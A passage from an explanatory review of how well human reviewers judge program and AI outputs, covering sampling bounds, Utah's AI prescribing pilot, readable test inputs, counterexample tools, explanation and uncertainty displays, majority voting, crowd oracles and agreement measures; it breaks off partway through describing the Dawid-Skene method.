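The researchers tried LEARN2FIX on 552 faulty programs from programming contests, all with numeric inputs and outputs. For the median program, the learned rule correctly judged between 75% and 84% of a separate set of tests, depending on how many questions the tool could ask. With a limit of ten questions, the tool asked about nearly half of the tests it generated, but with a limit of 30 it asked about only a quarter. About a quarter of the generated tests for the median program were failures, and with the 30-question limit, failures made up twice that share of the tests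 the tool asked about.

But the researchers used the corrected version of each program as the oracle instead of a person, so every answer was right. The learning method depends on this, because it looks for a rule that fits every answer exactly. If a user wrongly approves the output for 3, 3, 3, the tool has to find a rule that makes an exception for that triangle, and it may then discard similar failures without having the user check them.

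If half of the 30 questions concerned failures, a judge with the error rates from Honfi and Micskei's experiment would give about nine wrong answers. People would probably do better on triangles, but contest programs can be much harder to judge. LEARN2FIX also searches only for more examples of a known fault, so someone who doesn't yet know of any failure can't use it.

### Choosing among a language model's answers

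Language models assign a probability to each word they write, but these probabilities are an awkward guide to whether an answer is right. A model can give the same answer as "Paris" or "It's Paris", so a low probability may only reflect the choice of words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore asked a model the same question several times and grouped the answers by meaning. If a share *pₖ* of the answers falls into group *k*, the semantic entropy in its simplest form is

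*H* = −Σ *pₖ* ln *pₖ*

If ten answers all have the same meaning, *H* is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, *H* is 0.69, and if all ten have different meanings, it is 2.3. A person with time for only a few checks could start with the questions that have the highest *H*.

This method has the same weakness as the confidence method. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an *H* of 0, so its answer goes to the bottom of the list. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for answers a model makes up arbitrarily, not for mistakes it has learned and makes consistently.

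### What a clean random sample shows

None of these methods tells a person how many failures remain among the unchecked outputs. A random sample does, within limits, because every output has the same chance of being in it. If a share *p* of all outputs are wrong, the probability that a random sample of *n* contains no wrong output is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

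The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Someone who checks 100 outputs and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 3% of all outputs are wrong. If the share were higher, a sample of 100 would have no errors less than one time in twenty. The upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n* if the sample has one error, and to about 6.3/*n* if it has two.

The calculation assumes that the judge notices every error. If the judge catches only a share *h* of the wrong outputs, as in the earlier formulas, then the chance that a random output leads to a justified rejection is *p* × *h*. Putting this in place of *p* gives an upper bound of

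3 / (*n* × *h*)

If a judge who catches 67% of errors finds none in a sample of 100 outputs, that only shows that at most about 4.5% of all the outputs are wrong. A larger sample doesn't help with a kind of error that the judge never notices.

Confirming a very low error rate takes a lot of checking. To show that at most one output in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect judge would have to check 3,000 outputs without finding an error, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. A judge who catches 67% of errors would have to check about 4,500, which takes 149 hours. A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs would almost certainly not appear in either sample, however serious it is.

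### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians review the system's work in three stages. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), a physician first approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

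KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers approximately the next 500 patients, while other accounts say it ends with the 500th patient. This makes little difference to the bound in the table, which is the highest error rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding no errors in one prescription per patient.

| Patients so far | Physician catches every error | Catches 67% | Catches 30% |
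|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The catch rate in the last column is plausible, since physicians caught about that share of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. A choice from a short list of acne treatments is probably easier to check, but the only way to know the catch rate for this task is to measure it, for instance by adding a few prescriptions known to be wrong.

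Physicians are also unlikely to agree with every prescription in the first stage. The company says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. If physicians disagreed with four of the first 100 prescriptions, the upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 9%. Not all of these disagreements would be errors, since two dermatologists might reasonably choose different creams.

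The weekly sample gives much less information at a time. If physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week and found no errors, the upper bound for that week would be about 14%. After ten such weeks it would fall to 1.5%, provided that neither the system nor its patients had changed. If the company updated the system in week five, the earlier checks would apply to a different program. The first 100 patients may also differ from the people who sign up later, so checks on their prescriptions may not apply to later patients.

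The purpose of checking also changes between the stages. In the first stage, a physician who notices an error can stop it from reaching the patient. In the second, the prescription goes out before the physician reviews it, and in the third, most prescriptions get no review. This may be acceptable here because the possible harm is limited, since the system can only choose among preapproved topical treatments and doesn't treat severe acne. KSL adds that patients have weekly check-ins and those who don't improve go to a clinician. These check-ins can reveal errors that the reviewing physician missed, though only after the patient has used the wrong treatment for a while.

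An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions, handles rare cases better. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and then a random sample of about 10%. If they find no errors in the first 250, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%. Had they reviewed only the first 250 renewals overall, a rarely prescribed class might have come up only twice. But once the 10% sampling begins, about nine in ten errors reach the pharmacy without a physician reviewing them.

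### Why selected failures don't give a failure rate

A sample chosen to contain failures can't replace a random one for estimating how often a program fails. In Groce and colleagues' experiment with news stories, 63% of the texts that the confidence method selected were failures, while the classifier got only 3.5% of all texts wrong. Someone who took 63% as the failure rate would overestimate it 18-fold. Likewise, if a team finds more failures this month than last, the program may have become worse or the selection method may have improved.

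The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to such a sample either. If a person checks the 100 answers with the lowest confidence and finds them all correct, the other answers are probably even more reliable, but only if errors are more common when confidence is low. The sample contains no evidence about surprise failures, which are wrong answers given with high confidence.

People can get both failures and a failure rate from the same checks if they choose at random within groups and then correct for the group sizes. Suppose that a program produces 1,000 outputs, of which a tool flags 100 as doubtful. Forty of the flagged outputs are wrong, as are 18 of the other 900, so the true error rate is 5.8%. A person checks 50 outputs from each group and finds 20 errors among the flagged ones and one among the others. That is 21 errors in 100 checks, or 21%. But the flagged outputs make up only a tenth of the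 total, so the right estimate is

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%

A random sample of 100 would have contained only about six errors. The drawback is that a single error in the larger group now changes the estimate a lot. If the person had found no errors there, the estimate would have been 4.0%, and with two it would have been 7.6%.

Active testing takes this further by giving outputs that are more likely to be wrong a higher probability of selection. Each result then counts in inverse proportion to that probability. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to choose which of a model's answers to label. The second model could be smaller than the tested model and needed no retraining as the labels came in. With the same number of labels, this gave better estimates of performance than choosing answers at random.

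The correction only works if every output has some chance of selection, so it fails when a tool always shows the 25 most doubtful outputs. Someone with time for 25 checks could instead review the 20 most doubtful outputs and five chosen at random from the rest. But even if all five are correct, the person can only conclude that at most about 45% of the rest are wrong. With so few checks, a person has to choose between finding failures and estimating how common they are.

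## Can each output be made easier to judge?

Instead of reducing the number of outputs to check, some methods try to make each one easier to judge by changing the test's input, showing the judge a revealing case, or putting evidence next to the output. These aids may help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones (discrimination, or *d′*), or they may only make people more inclined to accept or to reject outputs in general.

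### Readable test inputs

People take longer to check generated inputs that look arbitrary, as McMinn, Stevenson and Harman (2010) described in *Reducing qualitative human oracle costs associated with automatically generated test data*. Afshan and McMinn (2011) explain in *An Investigation into Qualitative Human Oracle Costs* that a test generator has no information about countries, names, dates or ages, so it fills these fields with arbitrary values.

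Afshan's thesis, *Search-Based Generation of Human Readable Test Data* (2013), gives the example of a Java method, `toCamel`, that should convert a string to lower case, capitalise each character that follows an underscore, and remove the underscores. It is easy to see that `my_string` should become `myString`, but a conventional generator produced the input `#qp}^bkJ';_ir9`. The thesis gives the correct output as `#qp}^bkJ';Ir9`, which is wrong because the J should be lower case.

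Afshan, McMinn and Stevenson (2013), in *Evolving Readable String Test Inputs Using a Natural Language Model*, made the generator prefer strings that resemble English. Their language model was far simpler than a modern one and only recorded how often each character follows another in *Moby Dick*. The score of a string with *n* characters is

score = [∏ P(*cᵢ* | *cᵢ₋₁*)]^(1/*n*)

where P(*cᵢ* | *cᵢ₋₁*) is the probability of a character given the one before it. For example, the probability of an *a* after a *w* is about 19%. Taking the *n*th root stops long strings from scoring lower just because they are long. The string "software" scores 0.143, while "0NytRV8*" scores 0.0005.

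The generator starts with a random string, changes characters at random, and keeps a change if it lowers the sum

distance from the branch + (1 − score)

The second part stays at 1 until the string reaches the branch, so until then only the distance matters. For example, the search favours characters whose codes are close to the underscore's when it is trying to reach the branch of `toCamel` that handles underscores. A conventional search stops once it reaches the branch, but the new one goes on improving the score until it has tried 100,000 strings. For `toCamel` it found `inererof_yo`, which isn't English but is easy to convert to `inererofYo`.

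To measure the effect, the researchers recruited crowd workers who said they could program. Each read a description of one of 17 methods from open-source projects and typed the output they expected for several inputs. Some inputs came from the conventional search and some from the new one. People were significantly faster with the readable strings for 10 of the 17 methods. The table gives mean times and the share of right answers for five methods and the averages across all 17.

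| Task | Seconds, conventional | Seconds, readable | Right, conventional | Right, readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace illegal characters in a class name | 40.3 | 15.1 | 74.8% | 97.2% |
| Remove punctuation and capitals from a name | 42.7 | 20.4 | 59.2% | 90.0% |
| Convert to camel case (`toCamel`) | 33.6 | 16.4 | 59.2% | 90.4% |
| Capitalise the first letter | 16.6 | 14.1 | 79.6% | 74.4% |
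| Decide whether an email address is valid | 7.5 | 9.8 | 89.6% | 72.0% |
| Average of all 17 methods | 18.6 | 12.0 | 83.0% | 87.2% |

Readable strings helped most when people had to work through the whole string. To capitalise a string, they only had to look at its first character, so the rest hardly mattered.

An answer counted as right if it matched what the method returned. Assuming the methods were correct, every wrong answer would have led to a false alarm in a real test. For `toCamel`, readable inputs would have cut the false alarm rate from 41% to 10%. But people never saw a wrong output, so we can't tell from the experiment whether readable inputs also reduce missed faults or make people better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones.

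Readable inputs can also make the task harder, as they seem to have done with email addresses. Afshan reports no significant loss of accuracy for any method, but the published p-values fit a test that compares right answers with all answers, when it should compare them with wrong ones. People got 224 of 250 answers right with the conventional strings and 180 of 250 with the readable ones. Chance seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, even though the answers covered only about 30 strings of each kind. This may be because a jumble of symbols is obviously not an email address, while a readable string can look like one and still break a rule.

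Natural inputs may also miss the odd cases that break programs. For example, testing a form with the name Taylor won't reveal that it rejects the apostrophe in O'Brien. To check for this, Afshan planted 1,308 small faults in the methods and ran both sets of tests. The readable tests caught 1,101 and the conventional ones 1,123. Afshan treats this difference as not significant. However, the readable tests caught fewer faults in four methods and more in none. Over half of the shortfall came from one method, which translates words into Pig Latin. A team could limit the loss by also running the random strings and checking automatically for crashes, so that no human has to judge those outputs.

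Natural inputs can also come from people or the web. In an earlier experiment for the same thesis, people supplied example inputs, and the search made small changes to them so that the results stayed readable. This made checking significantly faster for 9 of 14 methods and more accurate for 2, but somebody has to supply the examples. Another approach finds examples on the web by turning names in the program into search queries, so a variable called `emailAddress` would lead to pages with real addresses. That only works if the programmer chose meaningful names.

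A generator can't learn from *Moby Dick* what a particular field is for. *An LLM-based Readability Measurement for Unit Tests’ Context-aware Inputs* (2024) criticises the language-model approach for this, because a readable value for `email` is an email address and a readable value for `city` is a city name. A string such as `inererof_yo` is easy to copy, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether a shop should deliver to that city.

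### Showing a counterexample

Readable inputs make the output of a single test easier to judge. Jahangirova and colleagues built OASIs for assertions that should hold on every run. It searches for a case where the assertion is wrong and shows that case to the user.

OASIs looks for false alarms first. Suppose a method returns *x* − *y*, and an assertion says that the result is never equal to *x*. OASIs replaces the assertion with a branch that the program takes only if the result equals *x*. A test generator then tries to reach that branch, as it would any other. It finds the inputs 1057 and 0, for which the method correctly returns 1057 and the assertion would fail.

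If it finds no false alarm within a minute, the tool looks for missed faults by planting small faults in the program. For the earlier assertion that the larger of two numbers must be at least as large as both, OASIs changes the line that stores the first number so that it stores its negative, and then searches for inputs that meet two conditions:

- The planted fault changes the value of some variable at the point where the assertion stands.
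- The assertion gives the same result as before.

The first condition rules out planted changes that make no difference. With the inputs −1 and −110, the altered method returns 1 instead of −1, and the assertion still passes. The user can repair the assertion by also requiring the result to equal one of the two inputs.

A counterexample shows that the assertion and the program disagree, but a person has to decide which is wrong. When the study's first author tried the tool on open-source libraries, four of the disagreements came from real bugs in a mathematics library. Changing the assertions in those cases would have made them agree with the bugs.

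In the improvement study, 29 people (19 doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers and 10 freelance developers) each repaired two assertions about a stack. One assertion raised false alarms, and the other, about removing the top item, missed faults. Fifteen people had OASIs and could rerun it after every change, while the other 14 worked without it. All of them knew which deficiency each assertion had, so the study did not test whether they would notice that an assertion needed repair.

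| Final assertion | With OASIs | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 67% | 21% |
| Partially correct | 33% | 43% |
| Neither | 0% | 36% |

The study's abstract swaps the two figures for people who had the tool, so it gives 33% as fully correct. That is actually the share for the harder assertion, the one that missed faults. Nobody fully repaired that assertion without the tool. A partially correct assertion caught more of the planted faults than the original but not all of them.

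The second assertion was hard to fix because developers had to list everything that must be true after the top item is removed. The original only checked that the item's place was empty. A better version also checks that the stack is one item shorter, and a complete one checks that every other item is unchanged. One developer wrote that the stack had become one item longer, so the assertion failed on every run. Nine of the 15 people with OASIs introduced a false alarm while fixing this assertion, but the tool reported it, and only three still had one at the end. Of the 14 people without the tool, five had a false alarm at the end.

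People using OASIs ended up with fewer false alarms and caught more faults, so the tool didn't just make their assertions looser or stricter. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the study used a single small class and the researchers scored the assertions with OASIs, which people who had the tool could keep using until it found nothing more to report. The study may also understate the benefit, because five of the 15 people with the tool had a version that stopped reporting missed faults once the second assertion was partially correct. Of the ten who had the full version, five repaired that assertion completely.

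The tool didn't save time overall. People who had it took an average of 44 minutes for both assertions, including 20 minutes waiting for it to run. The others took 34 minutes, though they timed themselves, and the freelancers among them may have overstated their hours. If a developer can do something else while the tool runs, using it takes up about 24 minutes of their attention instead of 34.

### Evidence next to an AI system's answer

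OASIs can test its counterexamples by running the program. A fact that an AI system has extracted from a document can't be tested this way, so the user has to compare it with the source. More text on the screen doesn't necessarily help, as the comments attached to model-written assertions showed.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support. They asked 162 people from a crowdsourcing platform to check 15 answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had swapped in false but plausible ones. Each participant could open one of the following next to each answer:

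- the whole article, which they could search
- the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer
- an explanation of the answer by a language model

Accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and these differences could be due to chance. But people accepted 86.5% of the answers when they had the explanation, compared with 71.5% for the article and 64.7% for the paragraphs. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, these figures determine how many wrong answers each group accepted:

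share of wrong answers accepted = ½ × [1 + (acceptance − accuracy) / 0.3]

For the explanation, this gives ½ × (1 + 0.057/0.3), or about 60%. The table shows the resulting error rates, along with *d′* and the criterion *c*, which is higher for people who are more inclined to accept.

| Support | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
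| Whole article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The values of *d′* are too close to tell apart, given that they combine many people, so none of the aids clearly made people better or worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The explanation and the paragraphs both saved time, but the explanation made people much more willing to accept answers, and the paragraphs made them somewhat more willing to reject them.

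About 21% of the answers that people accepted with the explanation were wrong, compared with 11% for the article and 9% for the paragraphs.

The explanations are faster to use, but they save time overall only if missed errors cause little work later. For 100 answers, the paragraphs take about 13 minutes longer than the explanations. With the paragraphs, people miss 12 fewer wrong answers but reject 22 more answers in total. If settling each rejection takes ten minutes, as in the earlier example, the paragraphs save time overall when a missed error would add more than about 19 minutes of work later.

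The explanations in this experiment were one-sided because the researchers told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. But participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had good reason to take a justification as a second opinion. The result may therefore not apply to explanations that argue both for and against an answer, which Irons and colleagues suggest testing.

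People judged simple answers, such as a location, with similar accuracy using any of the three aids. For lists and summaries, they were more accurate with the whole article than with the explanation. Three paragraphs may not contain everything that a summary draws on, which could be why people given the paragraphs rejected correct answers more often.

### Laying out a model's reasoning

A designer can rearrange what the user already has to read instead of adding evidence. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, did this with worked solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A solution converts the width from 60 inches to 5 feet and the length from 120 inches to 10 feet, then multiplies them to get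 50.

The researchers showed such solutions to 125 students in one of four formats: ordinary text, text revealed one step at a time, lines that looked like program code, or a diagram with arrows from each number to the results that depend on it. The last three formats also included a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Format | Right verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
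|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Step by step | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each student judged one correct solution and nine incorrect ones, because the researchers wanted to cover nine types of error without tiring anyone. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. The higher scores could simply mean that students became more suspicious.

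Students caught 84% to 95% of the wrong solutions with the diagram, compared with 71% to 82% with ordinary text, depending on how they judged the one correct solution. But with about 31 students per format, each judging one correct solution, there is too little evidence to say whether false alarms also rose.

The share of faulty steps that students identified is better evidence that they could tell correct solutions from faulty ones. The solutions had four to seven steps, so someone who rejected everything and guessed the step would usually name the wrong one. The improvement from 66.1% to 85.2% suggests that students with the diagram understood more of what had gone wrong. The formats combined several features, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the arrows, the summary or the colours.

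The time saved was small, and no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper also reports the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying mistake. The separate comparisons of the diagram with ordinary text are more useful, and they show clear improvements in verdicts (p = 0.003) and in identifying the faulty step (p < 0.001).

### Showing how uncertain the model is

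Showing people the model's uncertainty could direct them to the answers, or the parts of an answer, that most need checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three such displays on 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model's answers, half of which were wrong, and could also follow links or search the web.

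One group saw no measure of the model's uncertainty. A second saw a single score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the model's arguments with a score for each. The model estimated these scores itself. The fourth group saw the answer with each word shaded according to how low a probability the model had assigned it while generating the text.

| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
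|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score per argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display significantly improved accuracy or saved time. People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI about six percentage points more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their *d′* was about 1.0, compared with 0.9 for people who were shown no uncertainty, so the shading mainly made them more willing to accept the AI's output.

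The quality of the scores may explain this result. Villavicencio and colleagues didn't select answers for the quality of their scores, because they wanted to show what current methods produce. Language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and if wrong answers look as certain as right ones, a person can't use the display to tell them apart. The answers were also hard to check. One participant reported verifying them carefully by web search and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right.

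People checked less when they saw scores for individual arguments. They opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. Their accuracy was about the same, so checking less did no measurable harm here. But they didn't finish sooner, perhaps because they spent the time reading the diagram.

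## Do several judges correct one another's mistakes?

If one person misses a third of the faults, a team can ask several people to judge each output and follow the majority. This works well when each judge is right more than half the time and the judges make different mistakes. It works much worse on the hardest outputs, because people often get those wrong for the same reason.

### Majority voting

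Suppose five people judge an output independently, and each has a probability *a* of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10*a*³(1 − *a*)² + 5*a*⁴(1 − *a*) + *a*⁵

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways that exactly three or exactly four of the five judges can be right. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 46% of the time, the majority is right about 43% of the time. Voting favors the answer that each judge is more likely to give, even when that answer is wrong.

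A judge has two error rates, and voting can reduce one without reducing the other. The table shows the formula's results for the error rates from two experiments described earlier, assuming that judges make mistakes independently.

| Judges | Faults caught by one | Faults caught by five | False alarms from one | False alarms from five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students reading generated tests | 67% | 80% | 25% | 10% |
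| Programmers reading model-written assertions | 49% | 48% | 26% | 12% |

For the programmers, voting would more than halve the false alarms but would not reduce the number of wrong assertions they accept. A team that worries more about missed faults can instead reject any output that at least two of the five judges reject. At the students' rates, this rule catches 96% of the faults and rejects 37% of the correct outputs.

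Five judges also spend five times as many hours reading as one. In the earlier example, one judge read 300 tests in ten hours, missed nine of the 30 faults and raised 54 false alarms. Five such judges would miss about five faults and raise about 16 false alarms. They would spend 40 more hours reading and save about six hours of investigating, so each additional fault they caught would take more than eight extra hours of work. A team can reduce the reading by stopping once three judges agree on an output. The majority verdict is the same as if all five had judged it, and if each judge is right 70% of the time, reaching it takes 3.9 verdicts per output on average.

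### Shared mistakes

The formula holds only if judges make mistakes independently of one another. But a misleading comment can lead everyone who reads it to make the same mistake.

Suppose people are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the outputs and 40% of the time on the rest. Each person is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 79% of the time, compared with 84% if people were right 70% of the time on every output. With 101 judges the figure falls to about 75%, because the majority is then almost always right about the easier outputs and almost always wrong about the harder ones.

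Some outputs are much harder to judge. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the faulty assertion about shared list elements noticed the error, so a majority of five would catch it less than 1% of the time. But most of the troublesome invariants in Staats and colleagues' experiment misled only some of the students, so a vote could have corrected many of those errors.

One way to measure the overlap is to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ* (0 if they are independent, 1 if the judges always err together), the panel is worth

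*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*]

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this to nine language models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never make the panel worth more than 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. The formula applies equally to people, but the correlation between their errors may be higher or lower.

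### Crowd workers as test oracles

In *CrowdOracles* (2013), Pastore, Mariani and Fraser had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, judge generated tests. Workers could click on the name of a method to read its documentation. For each assertion in a test, they chose one of four answers:

- The assertion is right.
- The documentation doesn't say enough to judge it.
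- The assertion is wrong, and the developer should remove it.
- The assertion is wrong, and the worker supplies the right one.

For the simple cases, the researchers planted faults in Java's standard stack class, which has clear documentation, and generated tests from the faulty versions with EvoSuite. They selected 21 tests with 50 assertions, 23 of which were wrong. One wrong assertion was that a new stack, with nothing in it, was not empty. The hard cases were four tests with seven assertions, based on real bugs in two open-source libraries that were more complicated to use.

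At first, when anyone could take part, fifty workers judged each of four simple tests and chose a wrong answer 62% of the time. They recognised only 20% of the wrong assertions as wrong. Taking the majority vote of five such workers would lower that to about 6%.

The researchers then added a qualification test with three short examples about a list. The first was a false claim that a new list isn't empty, and the second was a correct claim that a list with one item has a size of one. The third gave the wrong kind of error for adding an item at an impossible position. Workers got 20 points for each right verdict and 20 for each of the two corrections. They needed 60 to pass, so they could qualify with three right verdicts and no corrections.

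Twenty qualified workers judged each test. They were right 90% of the time on the simple cases and 69% on the hard ones. On the simple cases they missed about 13% of the wrong assertions and rejected 8% of the correct ones. On the hard cases they missed 22% and rejected 38%. Workers who noticed a wrong assertion could usually repair it. In the simple cases 87% of their corrections were right, as were 19 of 20 in the hard ones.

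The researchers combined the verdicts by accepting an answer if a large enough share of the workers chose it, and otherwise left the assertion undecided. They also drew smaller groups at random from the 20 workers to see how many workers a team would need. A vote counted as right only if it gave the right one of the four answers, a stricter standard than accepting or rejecting correctly.

| Cases | Workers | Share who must agree | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
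|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 5 | 60% | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| Simple | 20 | 60% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Simple | 20 | 90% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Hard | 5 | 60% | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Hard | 20 | 60% | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Hard | 20 | 90% | 14% | 71% | 14% |

In the simple cases, five workers were nearly enough, and 20 made no wrong decisions. In the hard cases, going from 5 to 20 workers at the 60% threshold only cut wrong decisions from about 33% to 29%, or two of the seven assertions. Both were still wrong at a 70% threshold, so at least 14 of the 20 workers had chosen the same wrong answer for each, and for one of them at least 18 had. Hiring more workers of the same kind would only have confirmed these mistakes. Seven assertions are too few to show how common such cases are, but they show that qualified people can agree almost unanimously on a wrong answer.

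Documentation explains part of this. One hard test creates a hash map, a table for looking up values, and passes it an initial capacity of 174. The test correctly asserts that the capacity is then 3, but workers expected 174. This library uses the number only to estimate a suitable capacity, while Java's own hash map uses it as the actual capacity. Workers who knew Java well may therefore have been more likely to make the mistake, and a harder qualification test might not have helped.

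Pastore and colleagues paid five cents per test plus five cents per assertion, so having five workers check all 21 simple tests cost $17.75. Delay was a bigger problem than cost. Unqualified workers returned 20 sets of answers per test in a median of four hours, but qualified workers took four days to return five sets, 17 days for ten and 26 days for 15. These times depend on how many qualified people were using the website in 2013.

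A qualification test isn't always enough. In *Mining Specifications from Documentation Using a Crowd*, Sun, Brown and colleagues asked workers on the same website about the order in which programs can call methods, such as whether adding an item to a set can fail immediately after the program empties the set. With only a qualification test, accuracy was between 42% and 52%. The researchers then had the system refuse contradictory answers, warn people who finished in under a minute and, if they ignored the warning, give them questions with known answers. Accuracy rose above 93%.

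Someone who always answered "false" would have scored nearly as well, because 91% to 94% of the proposed rules were false. The share of true rules found is a more informative measure. The workers, who saw an automatic tool's answers, raised it from 40% to 54% for one class and from 79% to 93% for another. Sun and colleagues read the explanations for 582 wrong answers and found that 18% contained correct reasoning followed by the wrong choice. Other voters can easily outvote a slip like that. Another 15% came from misunderstanding what the rules meant, a mistake that several voters may share.

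### Covering more or checking twice

A group can use its time to judge more outputs or to judge the same ones again. Shinsel, Kulesza and colleagues (2011), in *Mini-Crowdsourcing End-User Assessment of Intelligent Assistants*, studied this choice with WYSIWYT/ML, the tool that helps users find messages a classifier has misfiled. Forty-eight students with little or no programming experience each had ten minutes to find the mistakes in nearly 200 messages. They did this four times with different messages, seeing the marks of 0, 1, 6 or 11 earlier users. If the earlier users disagreed, the tool displayed the more common mark larger.

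| Earlier users | Mistakes found in total | Mistakes that the earlier users approved | Mistakes found per ten minutes of everyone's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | – | 12.7 |
| 1 | 17.0 | 3.1 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 21.8 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 11 | 24.1 | 6.9 | 2.0 |

With 11 earlier users, about four mistakes remained undiscovered, compared with 16 for someone working alone. But the last five users together found only two or three new mistakes, because people kept finding the same ones.

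The group of six approved more wrongly filed messages than the single user or the group of 11. Six people judge far more messages than one person does, so they have more chances to approve a wrongly filed message, but they rarely judge the same one. If each person made about 55 marks, the average in the earlier experiment with this tool, six people would mark each message fewer than two times on average, and one or two votes can't correct many mistakes. Eleven people would mark each message about three times. The majority mark was right 88% of the time with one earlier user, 91% with six and 94% with 11. There were three or four false alarms at every group size.

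Participants kept checking messages themselves instead of leaving the work to others. They found 10 to 12 mistakes themselves in every condition and often rechecked messages that earlier users had marked. Sorting the messages by the classifier's confidence was a cheaper way to improve than adding people. Participants who spent more time sorting this way found about as many mistakes as the others did with the next larger group.

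### Agreement corrected for chance

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers. A team that doesn't know them can still measure how often its judges agree. But two people who approve almost everything will agree most of the time even if they never read the outputs. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

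Suppose two reviewers, Ann and Ben, judge the same 100 outputs.

| | Ben accepts | Ben rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann accepts | 85 | 5 |
| Ann rejects | 5 | 5 |

Suppose two judges agree on 90 of 100 outputs, and each accepts 90 and rejects 10. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 81% of the outputs and both reject 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If they had both accepted 45 outputs and both rejected 45, they would still have agreed on 90, but kappa would have been 0.80.

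Two judges' raw agreement can look much higher than their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two people labelled 240 AI-written texts about bushfires. They agreed 90.8% of the time on whether a text overstated someone's legal status, but their kappa was only 0.56.

Kappa is often low when faults are rare, even if the judges are accurate. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives the example of two people who are each right 90% of the time when 95% of the items belong to one category. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the items, but chance agreement is about 76%, so kappa is only 0.25. (The paper's own figure, −0.05, comes from a rougher calculation.)

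### Estimating each judge's errors without the right answers

Kappa gives one number for a pair of judges, so it doesn't show which is better. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each judge's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. They developed the method for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient.

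The method relies on the fact that each half of the problem would be easy if someone had already solved the other half. If we knew which outputs were wrong, we could count each judge's mistakes. If we knew how reliable each judge was, we could work out which outputs were probably wrong. So the method starts with a guess and alternates between the two:

1. Give each output a provisional probability *q* of being wrong, such as the share of judges who rejected it.
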